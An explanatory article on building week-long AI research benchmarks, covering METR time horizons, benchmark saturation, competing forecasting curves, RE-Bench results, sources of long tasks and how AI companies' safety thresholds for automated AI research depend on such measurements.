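# Benchmarks of week-long AI research tasks: how to build them and what they show that short tasks miss

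## What a week-long research task is, and why evaluators want one

Benchmarks of week-long research tasks test how much AI research and engineering AI systems can do unaided. Each task would take a suitably skilled person one to two working weeks, or 40 to 80 hours. Examples include finding out why a training method fails or whether a published result holds for larger models. The evaluators test an agent, an AI model that works by itself, running commands and reading the results. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The evaluators also set a budget of time, computing power and money for each attempt.

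A result therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compared five models on the same tasks using its old and new testing software. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse under the new software, which METR (2026) took as fair evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts.

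### Human time and running time

A week-long task is one that would take a suitably skilled person a week of working hours. Those hours are the task's human time, which can differ greatly from its running time, the number of hours an agent takes or the evaluators allow it.

In an invented example, a team trains a small language model in a number format that saves memory, and the model comes out less accurate than one trained in the standard format. The task is to find the cause and recover the lost accuracy. An experienced researcher who has never seen the code needs 60 working hours: ten to read the code and reproduce the drop in accuracy, thirty to test explanations and discard most of them, and twenty to build and check a fix. She starts ten training runs of an hour and a half each, nearly all of them overnight. An agent does its reading and writing in four hours but has to wait for its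 ten training runs, so it finishes after 19 hours. It is still a 60-hour task, because its length is measured in human working time. On hardware a third as fast, the agent would need 49 hours, while the human time would hardly change, because the researcher's overnight runs would still finish before morning. An agent that keeps returning to the same wrong explanation could run for 100 hours without producing anything to submit.

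Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the agent's set-up and the company hosting the model.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. The people METR pays to attempt its tasks are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The difference could be large for a 40-hour task, because a newcomer may spend a good part of the first few days learning how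 the code fits together.

A task's human baseline is the set of results from people who attempt it under recorded conditions. In a junior-researcher baseline, those people are in their first years of research work. The baseline shows how often junior researchers succeed at the task and how good their work is, while the human time only defines how long the task is.

METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The invented task above is similar, because the researcher chooses her sixth training run based on the first five.

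METR also uses human time to grade agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators run the agent on tasks of many lengths and estimate the length at which its success rate falls to that level. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the agent can work alone. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it estimated at the time as 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

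### How the task suites ran out

METR's first suite combined three sets of software and research tasks that take humans from one second to 16 hours (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). The shortest tasks included simple factual questions, such as one about the syntax of a programming language. In a longer task, described in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the goal is to write custom code for graphics processors to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. This takes a programmer about eight hours.

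The wide range let METR put very different models on one scale. According to Lee, GPT-2 could do tasks that took a programmer about two seconds. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reached four minutes, and o1 reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February 2026.

By then METR had already enlarged the suite once. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new selection changed some results considerably. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because of the changed tasks and chance variation between runs. METR had measured human baselines for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates of the human time for the other 26.

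METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that its tasks are almost too easy to tell the best models apart. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch up near the maximum. Lee points out that a time horizon estimate instead becomes very uncertain, because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. When failures are rare, there is little data to fix the upper end of the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

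METR could place the next strong model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, only at "at least 16 hours". Just 5 of the suite's 228 tasks run to 16 hours or longer, the news site The Decoder reported in May 2026. That month, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The hardest tasks, such as repairing the steering of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, take people about 30 hours by Lee's account, so none is as long as a working week.

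The gap matters more because AI models are improving quickly. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That rate may not hold beyond the range METR trusts, but if it did, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 40 in a little under six months and to 80 in about ten months. An evaluator who waits until the old tasks can no longer measure the leading models has very little time to build new ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026.

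### Who needs longer tasks

Much of the demand for week-long tasks comes from AI companies' own goals and safety policies, and from the outsiders who check them. Those policies single out AI research because a system that does it well can help build a more capable successor. Anthropic gives this as a reason for testing AI research before other fields, since faster progress there could quickly bring on all the other dangers its policy covers.

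OpenAI has made the most direct claim. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines an automated research intern as a system that works under the direction of people and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

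Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's daily work. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

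The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions do not refute the claim. But they make it hard to test, because even a weak agent can finish almost anything with enough direction. Real interns need direction too, so to find out whether a system works at an intern's level, an evaluator would have to give agents and actual interns the same tasks with the same amount of help. The tasks would have to take a few days, at least three times as long as the upper end of that four-to-eight-hour group.

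Anthropic once used a similar measure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required extra safeguards once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A second, higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems improve. Anthropic considered it enough, for ruling out both, to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks.

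A model that fails at an afternoon's programming cannot do a researcher's job, but a model that succeeds may or may not be able to, and more tasks of the same length will not settle it. Anthropic was in roughly this position by February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded in its log of policy changes that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Tasks of a week or two would have been closer to the job, but they would still have needed a junior-researcher baseline. An agent that completes 40% of such tasks could be well below or well above an entry-level researcher, depending on how many the researcher completes.

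Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month and dropped the entry-level threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, counts the threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases. In the first, Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress of AI capabilities, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, a year at the doubled rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity need not double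 progress.

Replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing a beginner, but comparing agents with beginners is a useful start. An agent that does worse than first-year researchers on projects of a week or two cannot replace the whole staff, and one that does better must still be compared with senior researchers. Checking the condition on cost also requires long tasks, because it depends on the agent's success rate on them, which success rates on two-hour tasks don't reliably predict. Suppose the researcher in the invented 60-hour task costs $100 an hour, also an invented figure. Her work costs $6,000, and five times that is $30,000. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of four, at $5,000 an attempt, costs $20,000 per success, which is within the limit if somebody can identify the successful attempt cheaply.

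The condition on the rate of progress is the one now in dispute. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. In an outside review of older models, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

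Week-long tasks can test the link between automation and a company's rate of progress, although no benchmark can measure that rate directly. They show which whole projects agents finish without a researcher stepping in, and whether a junior colleague would have done them just as well. Tasks that end at 30 hours cannot show this for projects that take a researcher weeks.

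## Why results on short tasks say too little about research

Scores on short tasks can understate or overstate an agent's research ability. Once strong models solve nearly all the tasks, the scores don't measure how much more those models can do. Short tasks also leave out much of what makes research hard, so a high score can make an agent look like a better researcher than it is. Harder short tasks would help distinguish strong models, but would still leave out those parts of research.

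### Hidden ability and missing work

When a model solves almost every task, its few remaining failures may be a poor measure of its ability. METR (2026) observes in a note on its statistical methods that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. High success rates also take many tasks to measure. In a separate note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that to estimate the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, an evaluator would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them broken or unfair.

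An evaluator could cut three two-hour tasks out of the invented 60-hour task: reproduce the drop in accuracy, check whether one named part of the network causes it, and write a fix for a known cause. An agent might pass all three and still fail the full task, because the evaluator has already chosen which explanation to test. The researcher spent half her time making that choice. None of the short tasks contains a dead end that the agent has to recognise and abandon. A training run takes an hour and a half, so a two-hour task has room for only one, and the agent never has to decide how to divide ten runs among competing ideas.

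Some evidence indicates that agents find this kind of work harder than its length suggests. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They also struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for relevant information. In 16 of the 32 failed o1 runs that the researchers read, the model gave up too early. Those models are old, and scores rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Leaving out messy work may therefore overstate what agents can do at a given moment without distorting the trend much.

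Making the tasks longer does not solve this problem by itself. AI companies train their models extensively with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct results on tasks that a program can grade. METR points out that any automatically scored task could be used for this training, which makes it hard to build one that does not overestimate real-world performance. A 60-hour task in which the agent only has to raise a score would have the same weakness.

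### RE-Bench: the same tasks with more time

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that METR built in 2024, provided early evidence that short trials overstate agents' ability. One task is to train a small chat model by reinforcement learning, and another is to use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. For the human baseline, 61 experts worked for eight hours each, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *Buildrix* (2026).

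*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises results in which agents of that period did better than human experts on AI research tasks with short time budgets and worse with long ones. An evaluator who tested only the short budgets would have ranked the agents above the experts. But the experts gained more from extra hours, and a project of a week or two requires that ability. The ranking alone does not show why the agents gained less. They may have settled on an early idea and polished it, or lost track of what they had tried.

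Agents have since matched what experts achieve in a working day on the RE-Bench tasks. METR counts a run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page that compiles METR's published logs, lists success rates of 1% for o1-preview, 19% for o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the chat-model task, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. With a success rate of 97%, RE-Bench is saturated. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no later results comparing time budgets, so it is not known whether experts would still overtake current agents if both had several days.

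The 97% also overstates Opus 4.6's ability as a researcher. RE-Bench tasks ask the agent to improve a score, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this type of optimisation task. When METR left out the tasks whose text and solutions are public, including all of RE-Bench, the model's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench results. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. But removing a few optimisation tasks shortened the horizon by 40%, so it is a poor guide to how well the model does other kinds of research.

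Results on tasks closer to published research have been less consistent. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5 the code for real research problems and compared its results with those in the original papers. The agent occasionally matched or beat the best human result, but its typical attempt was far worse. On one task, its best score in three attempts was 80.4 and its average was 30.75. In a six-day study of open research problems, whose answers no program could grade, an agent completed substantial engineering, but experts rejected both papers it produced.

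### One horizon, several forecasts

An evaluator could do without long tasks if success on them followed from success on short ones by a known formula. The simplest candidate assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this to explain METR's data. On this view a task is a series of steps that must all succeed, and a longer task has more of them. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *t* is the human time of the task, the probability of success is

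p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability that an agent completes it. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

METR uses a logistic curve instead. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

The slope is *b*, and a larger *b* means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Two horizons are enough to calculate it. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so *b* times log2(289/27) equals the natural logarithm of 4. Therefore *b* is 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.405.

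These figures are old and only illustrate the arithmetic. A task ten times as long as the 50% horizon would take a person about 48 hours, a little over a working week. If the failure rate is constant, the agent's chance of success is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, whereas the logistic curve gives about 21%.

The constant rate fits Opus 4.5 badly, since it implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. Ord has also given it up, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as p(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k), where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the constant-rate formula when *k* is 1, but success falls more slowly on long tasks when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates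 of *k* for AI models cluster around 0.6, which would give about a 6% chance of success on the 48-hour task.

| Human time of the task | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 93% | 84% | 79% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 21% |

The three forecasts stay within 15 percentage points of each other up to about ten hours, but at 48 hours the highest is about 200 times the lowest. Ord reports that the logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, so the data give little reason to prefer the 21% forecast over the 6% one. A good fit also doesn't establish a cause. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats the logistic curve as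 a convenient form without claiming that a model's reasoning degrades that way.

Even if an evaluator trusts the logistic curve, its forecasts depend on its slope, which failures on very short tasks strongly influence. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became much steeper without the failures on easy tasks. The steeper curve and shorter 50% horizon also lower the forecast for week-long tasks, even though the only change was better results on short ones.

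METR found that reasonable alternative curves can double the 80% horizon of recent models. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, its forecast for the 48-hour task would drop from 21% to 13%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because its formula ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An 80% horizon of 2.7 minutes would raise the forecast to 34%. The 50% horizon is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the slope unchanged, the forecast ranges from 13% to 38% across that interval.

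The choice of curve also affects comparisons with people. Ord cites an estimate of *k* for people of about 0.37, well below the figure for agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would complete about 20% of tasks ten times that length and the agent about 6%. On very short tasks the agent would do better. This resembles the reversal on research tasks between short and long budgets, but it may arise only because METR's human data combine people of different ability. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture produces a slower decline in success even if each person fails at a constant rate.

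### A tenfold increase in length is not a fixed step in difficulty

All these formulas assume that human time measures difficulty the same way at every task length. In METR's logistic curve, for example, each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They used METR's record of 26 AI models' successes and failures on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was and how difficulty rises with human time.

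Tasks that take a person about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a person needs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

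Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by dividing METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch. The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the re-analysis barely changes the estimates for those models.

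This matters more for tasks longer than those in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why such tasks should follow the same line, and consider another flat or steep stretch quite plausible. If difficulty stopped rising at 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 would succeed on half of all 48-hour tasks instead of 21%. If difficulty rose more steeply, for instance because a newcomer has to keep far more of a project in mind, the figure could be close to zero. METR's suite has no tasks long enough to show which is right.

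### The case for predicting from short tasks

The best argument for short tasks is that evaluators can run many of them. METR's original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. The same time would cover only 42 attempts at a 60-hour task. Results on short tasks also provide some evidence of general ability, since models that succeed on one task tend to succeed on others. Nguyen and Fithian gave each model a single ability score based on all its results, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's time horizons.

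If the logistic curve were right, short tasks would even be the more efficient choice. Consider two hypothetical agents with the slope calculated above, one that completes half of all 16-hour tasks and another that completes half of all 80-hour tasks. They would succeed on 83% and 93% of one-hour tasks, and on 37% and 60% of 40-hour tasks. Because the gap is narrower on the one-hour tasks, an evaluator would need more of them to tell the agents apart with the same confidence, but fewer than three times as many, and each takes a fortieth of the human time.

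RE-Bench roughly tests the curve at eight hours, well inside METR's range. The logistic curve gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task, but the model succeeded in 62% of its RE-Bench runs. For Opus 4.6, a curve with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope gives 56%, but the model succeeded in 97% of its runs. This test uses only seven tasks, and the curve describes the average eight-hour task, not this particular kind. But METR included the RE-Bench results in the data it used to estimate the horizons, which should have made those results easier to match. If predictions from length alone can miss by about 40 points on optimisation tasks, they are unlikely to do well on a week of open-ended research, where there is no data to correct them.

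Experiments that lengthen a task and change nothing else give the argument more support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks of adjustable length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant proportion for each unit of added length. In those cases, an evaluator could measure the decline on short versions and extrapolate. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed, so results on shorter versions would have given no warning. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, so a rate of decline measured on one kind would not carry over to another. Research is also less uniform than a generated task, because each experiment depends on what the earlier ones showed.

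A geometric decline on each task can look quite different in METR's data, which combine many tasks. In another invented example, an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but its 50% horizon is one hour for half of the tasks and 100 hours for the rest. Its average success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on 20-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more dependable as tasks get longer only because it already fails nearly all of the harder half of the tasks at ten hours.

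Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same METR curve could come from agents whose risk of failure falls, stays level or rises during a task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 9% of its 50% horizon, so Ord's conclusion that the risk declines as a task goes on does not follow from the curve. This matters for week-long research because an agent whose mistakes accumulate would be least reliable in the last days of a project.

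Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information, since they show whether an agent fails some tasks every time or most tasks some of the time. Zhao used METR's records of repeated attempts and found no clear sign that the risk of failure declines for any model. For the five strongest models in the older set of records, the results suggested a rising risk. In the newer set, that finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Both results rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

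Zhao concludes that settling the question requires the same task at several lengths. The invented 60-hour task could provide these, but an evaluator would first have to build it. The evaluator could then run the agent many times and record how often it completes each stage: reproducing the drop in accuracy (10 hours into the project for a person), finding the cause (40 hours) and delivering a working fix (60 hours). If the agent completes the first stage in 80% of runs and its failure rate is constant, it should find the cause in 41% and finish in 26%. A result well below 26% would be evidence that the risk of failure rises during the project.

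## Choosing a problem that takes a person a week or two

A task can take a person two weeks because there is a lot to do or because nobody knows at the start what will work. Translating a large program into another programming language takes weeks because there is so much code. Most of the time spent finding out why a training method fails goes into pursuing explanations that turn out to be wrong. Only the search for an explanation tests research judgment, which includes choosing what to try next and knowing when to abandon it.

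### Could a manager split the work in advance?

Evaluators can check a problem by asking whether a manager could split it into independent half-day pieces before anyone starts. If so, the problem is long because it contains a lot of work, and evaluators would learn nearly as much by setting the pieces as separate tasks. In the invented 60-hour task about lost accuracy, a manager could assign the first ten hours in advance, for reading the code and reproducing the drop, but not most of the other 50, because that work depends on a cause nobody knows yet.

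Looking for longer tasks will not by itself turn up more uncertain ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee, argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people cannot share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. A day's work on a simple browser game has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month of software work divides quite well, and a team usually finishes it faster than one person. The post suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture may be an exception.

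The same post estimates that agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a web browser, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure is an informal judgment based on a few demonstrations, and precise instructions may have helped the agents as much as being able to divide the work did. Even so, a benchmark of 80-hour tasks could give very different results depending on which projects its designers picked.

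The test should also give the manager only an hour or two to divide the task, because a division that takes three days is part of the work. Planned Obsolescence guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole plan to work on the parts might take two months.

A task can also be hard to split among people without requiring much judgment. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) contains 69 software tasks with 574 steps in total, between 5 and 15 per task. Agents build each step on their own earlier code, so a manager could not give the steps to different people at once. The tasks test whether an agent can keep its own code in good order, which researchers also need to do. But the designers could write out the steps beforehand, so the agent does not have to discover what the next one should be. An evaluator who finds that a task cannot be split should therefore check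 whether the later pieces depend on results that nobody has yet. If they do, the task tests judgment.

Planned Obsolescence describes a colleague's proposal for a related measure, the calendar time that a large team would need. A task made up of twenty independent half-day pieces would take one person two weeks, while twenty people could finish it in half a day, plus the time to combine the results. If twenty people would still need a week for a two-week task, most of the work has to happen in sequence. Team time and solo time have been very similar on METR's tasks, which the author describes as taking up to about 20 hours. The two may differ more on longer tasks, and evaluators would have to guess the team time unless they paid for a team.

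Most large projects contain both sorts of work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 large software projects, argues that effort rises faster than the size of the software because engineers have to investigate an unfamiliar system and form hypotheses about it. The useful quantity to measure is the share of hours spent on work that a manager could assign on the first morning.

### Where problems come from

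Evaluators have drawn long tasks from six main sources, which differ in how much the participant (a person or an agent) has to decide.

| Source of the problem | What it tests | What sets its length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding an existing program | Designing and finishing a large piece of software | An expert's estimate | Any doubt about the goal or whether it is possible |
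| Improving a fixed measure | Engineering and repeated experiments | A time limit, because the work has no natural end | Choosing the question and the measure |
| Reproducing a published paper | Turning a description into working experiments | The number and size of the experiments | Having the idea |
| Matching a paper without seeing its method | Finding a method that works | A time limit | Choosing the question and the measure |
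| Answering an unpublished research question | Choosing hypotheses, experiments and evidence | A time limit, often far shorter than the original project | Choosing the question |
| Taking real work from a research team | The work that researchers actually hand over | The team's records or estimates | Work that the team keeps for itself |

Existing programs are the easiest source of very long tasks, because evaluators know that a solution exists and can compare outputs exactly. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI built with METR, agents rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 466* that this requires devising a structure for the whole program. The time a person would need is hard to estimate. For one program of about 16,000 lines, Epoch AI's estimate is 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. Models have also probably seen the original code in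 training, since the programs are open source.

Tasks with a fixed measure are closer to AI research. Six of the 26 tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026) are in machine learning. One is to extend the amount of text a small language model can handle from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of words in which a model reads text. Agents get 4 to 18 hours of running time per task, which is not a measure of how long a person would take. For *SWE-Marathon*, which also includes machine learning and optimisation, *BixBench3* (2026) lists limits of 2 to 10 hours for agents and estimates of 40 to 400 hours for human experts.

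A participant can work on improving a score for two days or two months, so the human time is undefined until the evaluators choose a target score and find out how long people take to reach it. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in judging how much human effort AI contributions to open optimisation problems are worth, and notes that people mostly report the successes.

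Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object that evaluators cannot tell from an improved score whether an agent can choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again. The objection is strongest for the choice of evidence, because the measure already determines what evidence counts. It is weaker for starting again, because if each experiment uses up a large part of the budget, a participant with a poor score still has to decide whether to repair the idea or drop it.

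Reproducing a paper removes much of this uncertainty, because the paper describes a method and reports that it worked. The amount of work varies greatly between benchmarks. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes PaperBench as a benchmark in which agents replicate leading machine learning papers from scratch. In CORE-Bench, agents start from the original code and data. A comparison in *ResearchGym* lists 12 hours for PaperBench and two for CORE-Bench. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about details the paper leaves out. A manager could often divide the work by giving each person one of the paper's experiments.

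If a task hides the paper's method, the agent has to find its own idea, and the result can still be scored automatically. Few papers are suitable for this. *ResearchGym* started with 1,387 papers from leading conferences in 2025 and used a language model and simple rules to remove those that lacked public code and data, had no experiments or needed too much hardware. From the remaining 90, the researchers chose five by hand, looking for objective grading, room for new ideas and experiments that would finish in a reasonable time. They picked recent papers so that the models they tested were unlikely to have been trained on them, but the training data of later models may include all five methods.

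Using an unpublished paper avoids the problem. Kirgis and colleagues used two in what they call shadow evaluations, in which an agent gets a paper's research question and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer. The researchers had worked on their questions for months, while the agent had six days. An evaluator who wants an 80-hour task would need to narrow such a question, which can give away what the researchers learned. For example, telling the participant which of four causes to investigate might save a month of work but also remove the best test of judgment.

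Tasks taken from a research team's real work are realistic, but they include only the ones researchers chose to hand to agents. In OpenAI's November 2026 summary, the longest tasks with a reported success rate were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Researchers may give longer projects to agents only after dividing them up.

A short job can also look long when the person being timed lacks background knowledge. When METR timed people on issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that rate, a job that takes a team member four hours would take a newcomer 20 to 72 hours. Evaluators can reduce the effect by asking the team to write down what a newcomer needs to know, and by timing one team member as well as outsiders.

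Even then, a task changes when an evaluator takes it out of its setting. Lee notes that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and people, that goals shift during a project, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* similarly notes that software tasks come bundled together and are hard to separate.

### What benchmark tasks lack, and the cost of adding it

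METR's original study of time horizons, first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), lists five differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task. The participant deals with no other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. The environment stays largely the same unless the participant changes it.

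These features are among METR's 16 messiness factors. The tasks had an average of 3.2 factors, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. In METR's main set of software tasks, each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, after controlling for task length. Extending that trend to research papers would be risky because the data stop at 8 factors, the models date from early 2025 or before, and METR chose the factors partly because it expected them to cause trouble for models.

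In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been performance on the messier half of its tasks, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. That figure is out of date now that strong models have nearly saturated METR's enlarged suite. His complaint about realism still applies to research, since even the messiest task in the original suite had fewer of the features that make a task messy than a research paper has.

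Each missing feature has a price, and the prices differ widely.

Automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer and reduces the need for sensible value judgments. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it also biases the choice of tasks, because evaluators pick those with a clear success or failure. Human grading removes the restriction on form, but Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on each question and days for each review, which limited them to two papers. If two experts each spend two days on a submission, grading 20 submissions takes 80 days of expert time.

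**Other agents.** Working with or against others requires coordination and predictions of what they will do. The evaluators could hire people to play colleagues, but those people would have to be available whenever the agent being tested needed an answer, including at night. Using AI models instead would be cheaper, but the score would then depend partly on those models, and the human baseline would need the same ones.

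A cap on computing time is easy to impose and may save money, but choosing the level is hard. If the cap is too generous, participants can try everything, and if it is too tight, one unlucky experiment decides the result. Trial attempts are the only reliable way to find a level in between.

**Mistakes that ruin an attempt.** METR avoided tasks where these were likely, partly to keep down the cost of its human baselines. Suppose a participant ruins an 80-hour attempt at the end of the third day. The evaluators can stop the attempt or pay for another 56 hours of work that can't succeed. Either way, they learn something about how often people fail but don't get a completion time. If half of all attempts end like this, getting three completion times takes about six attempts.

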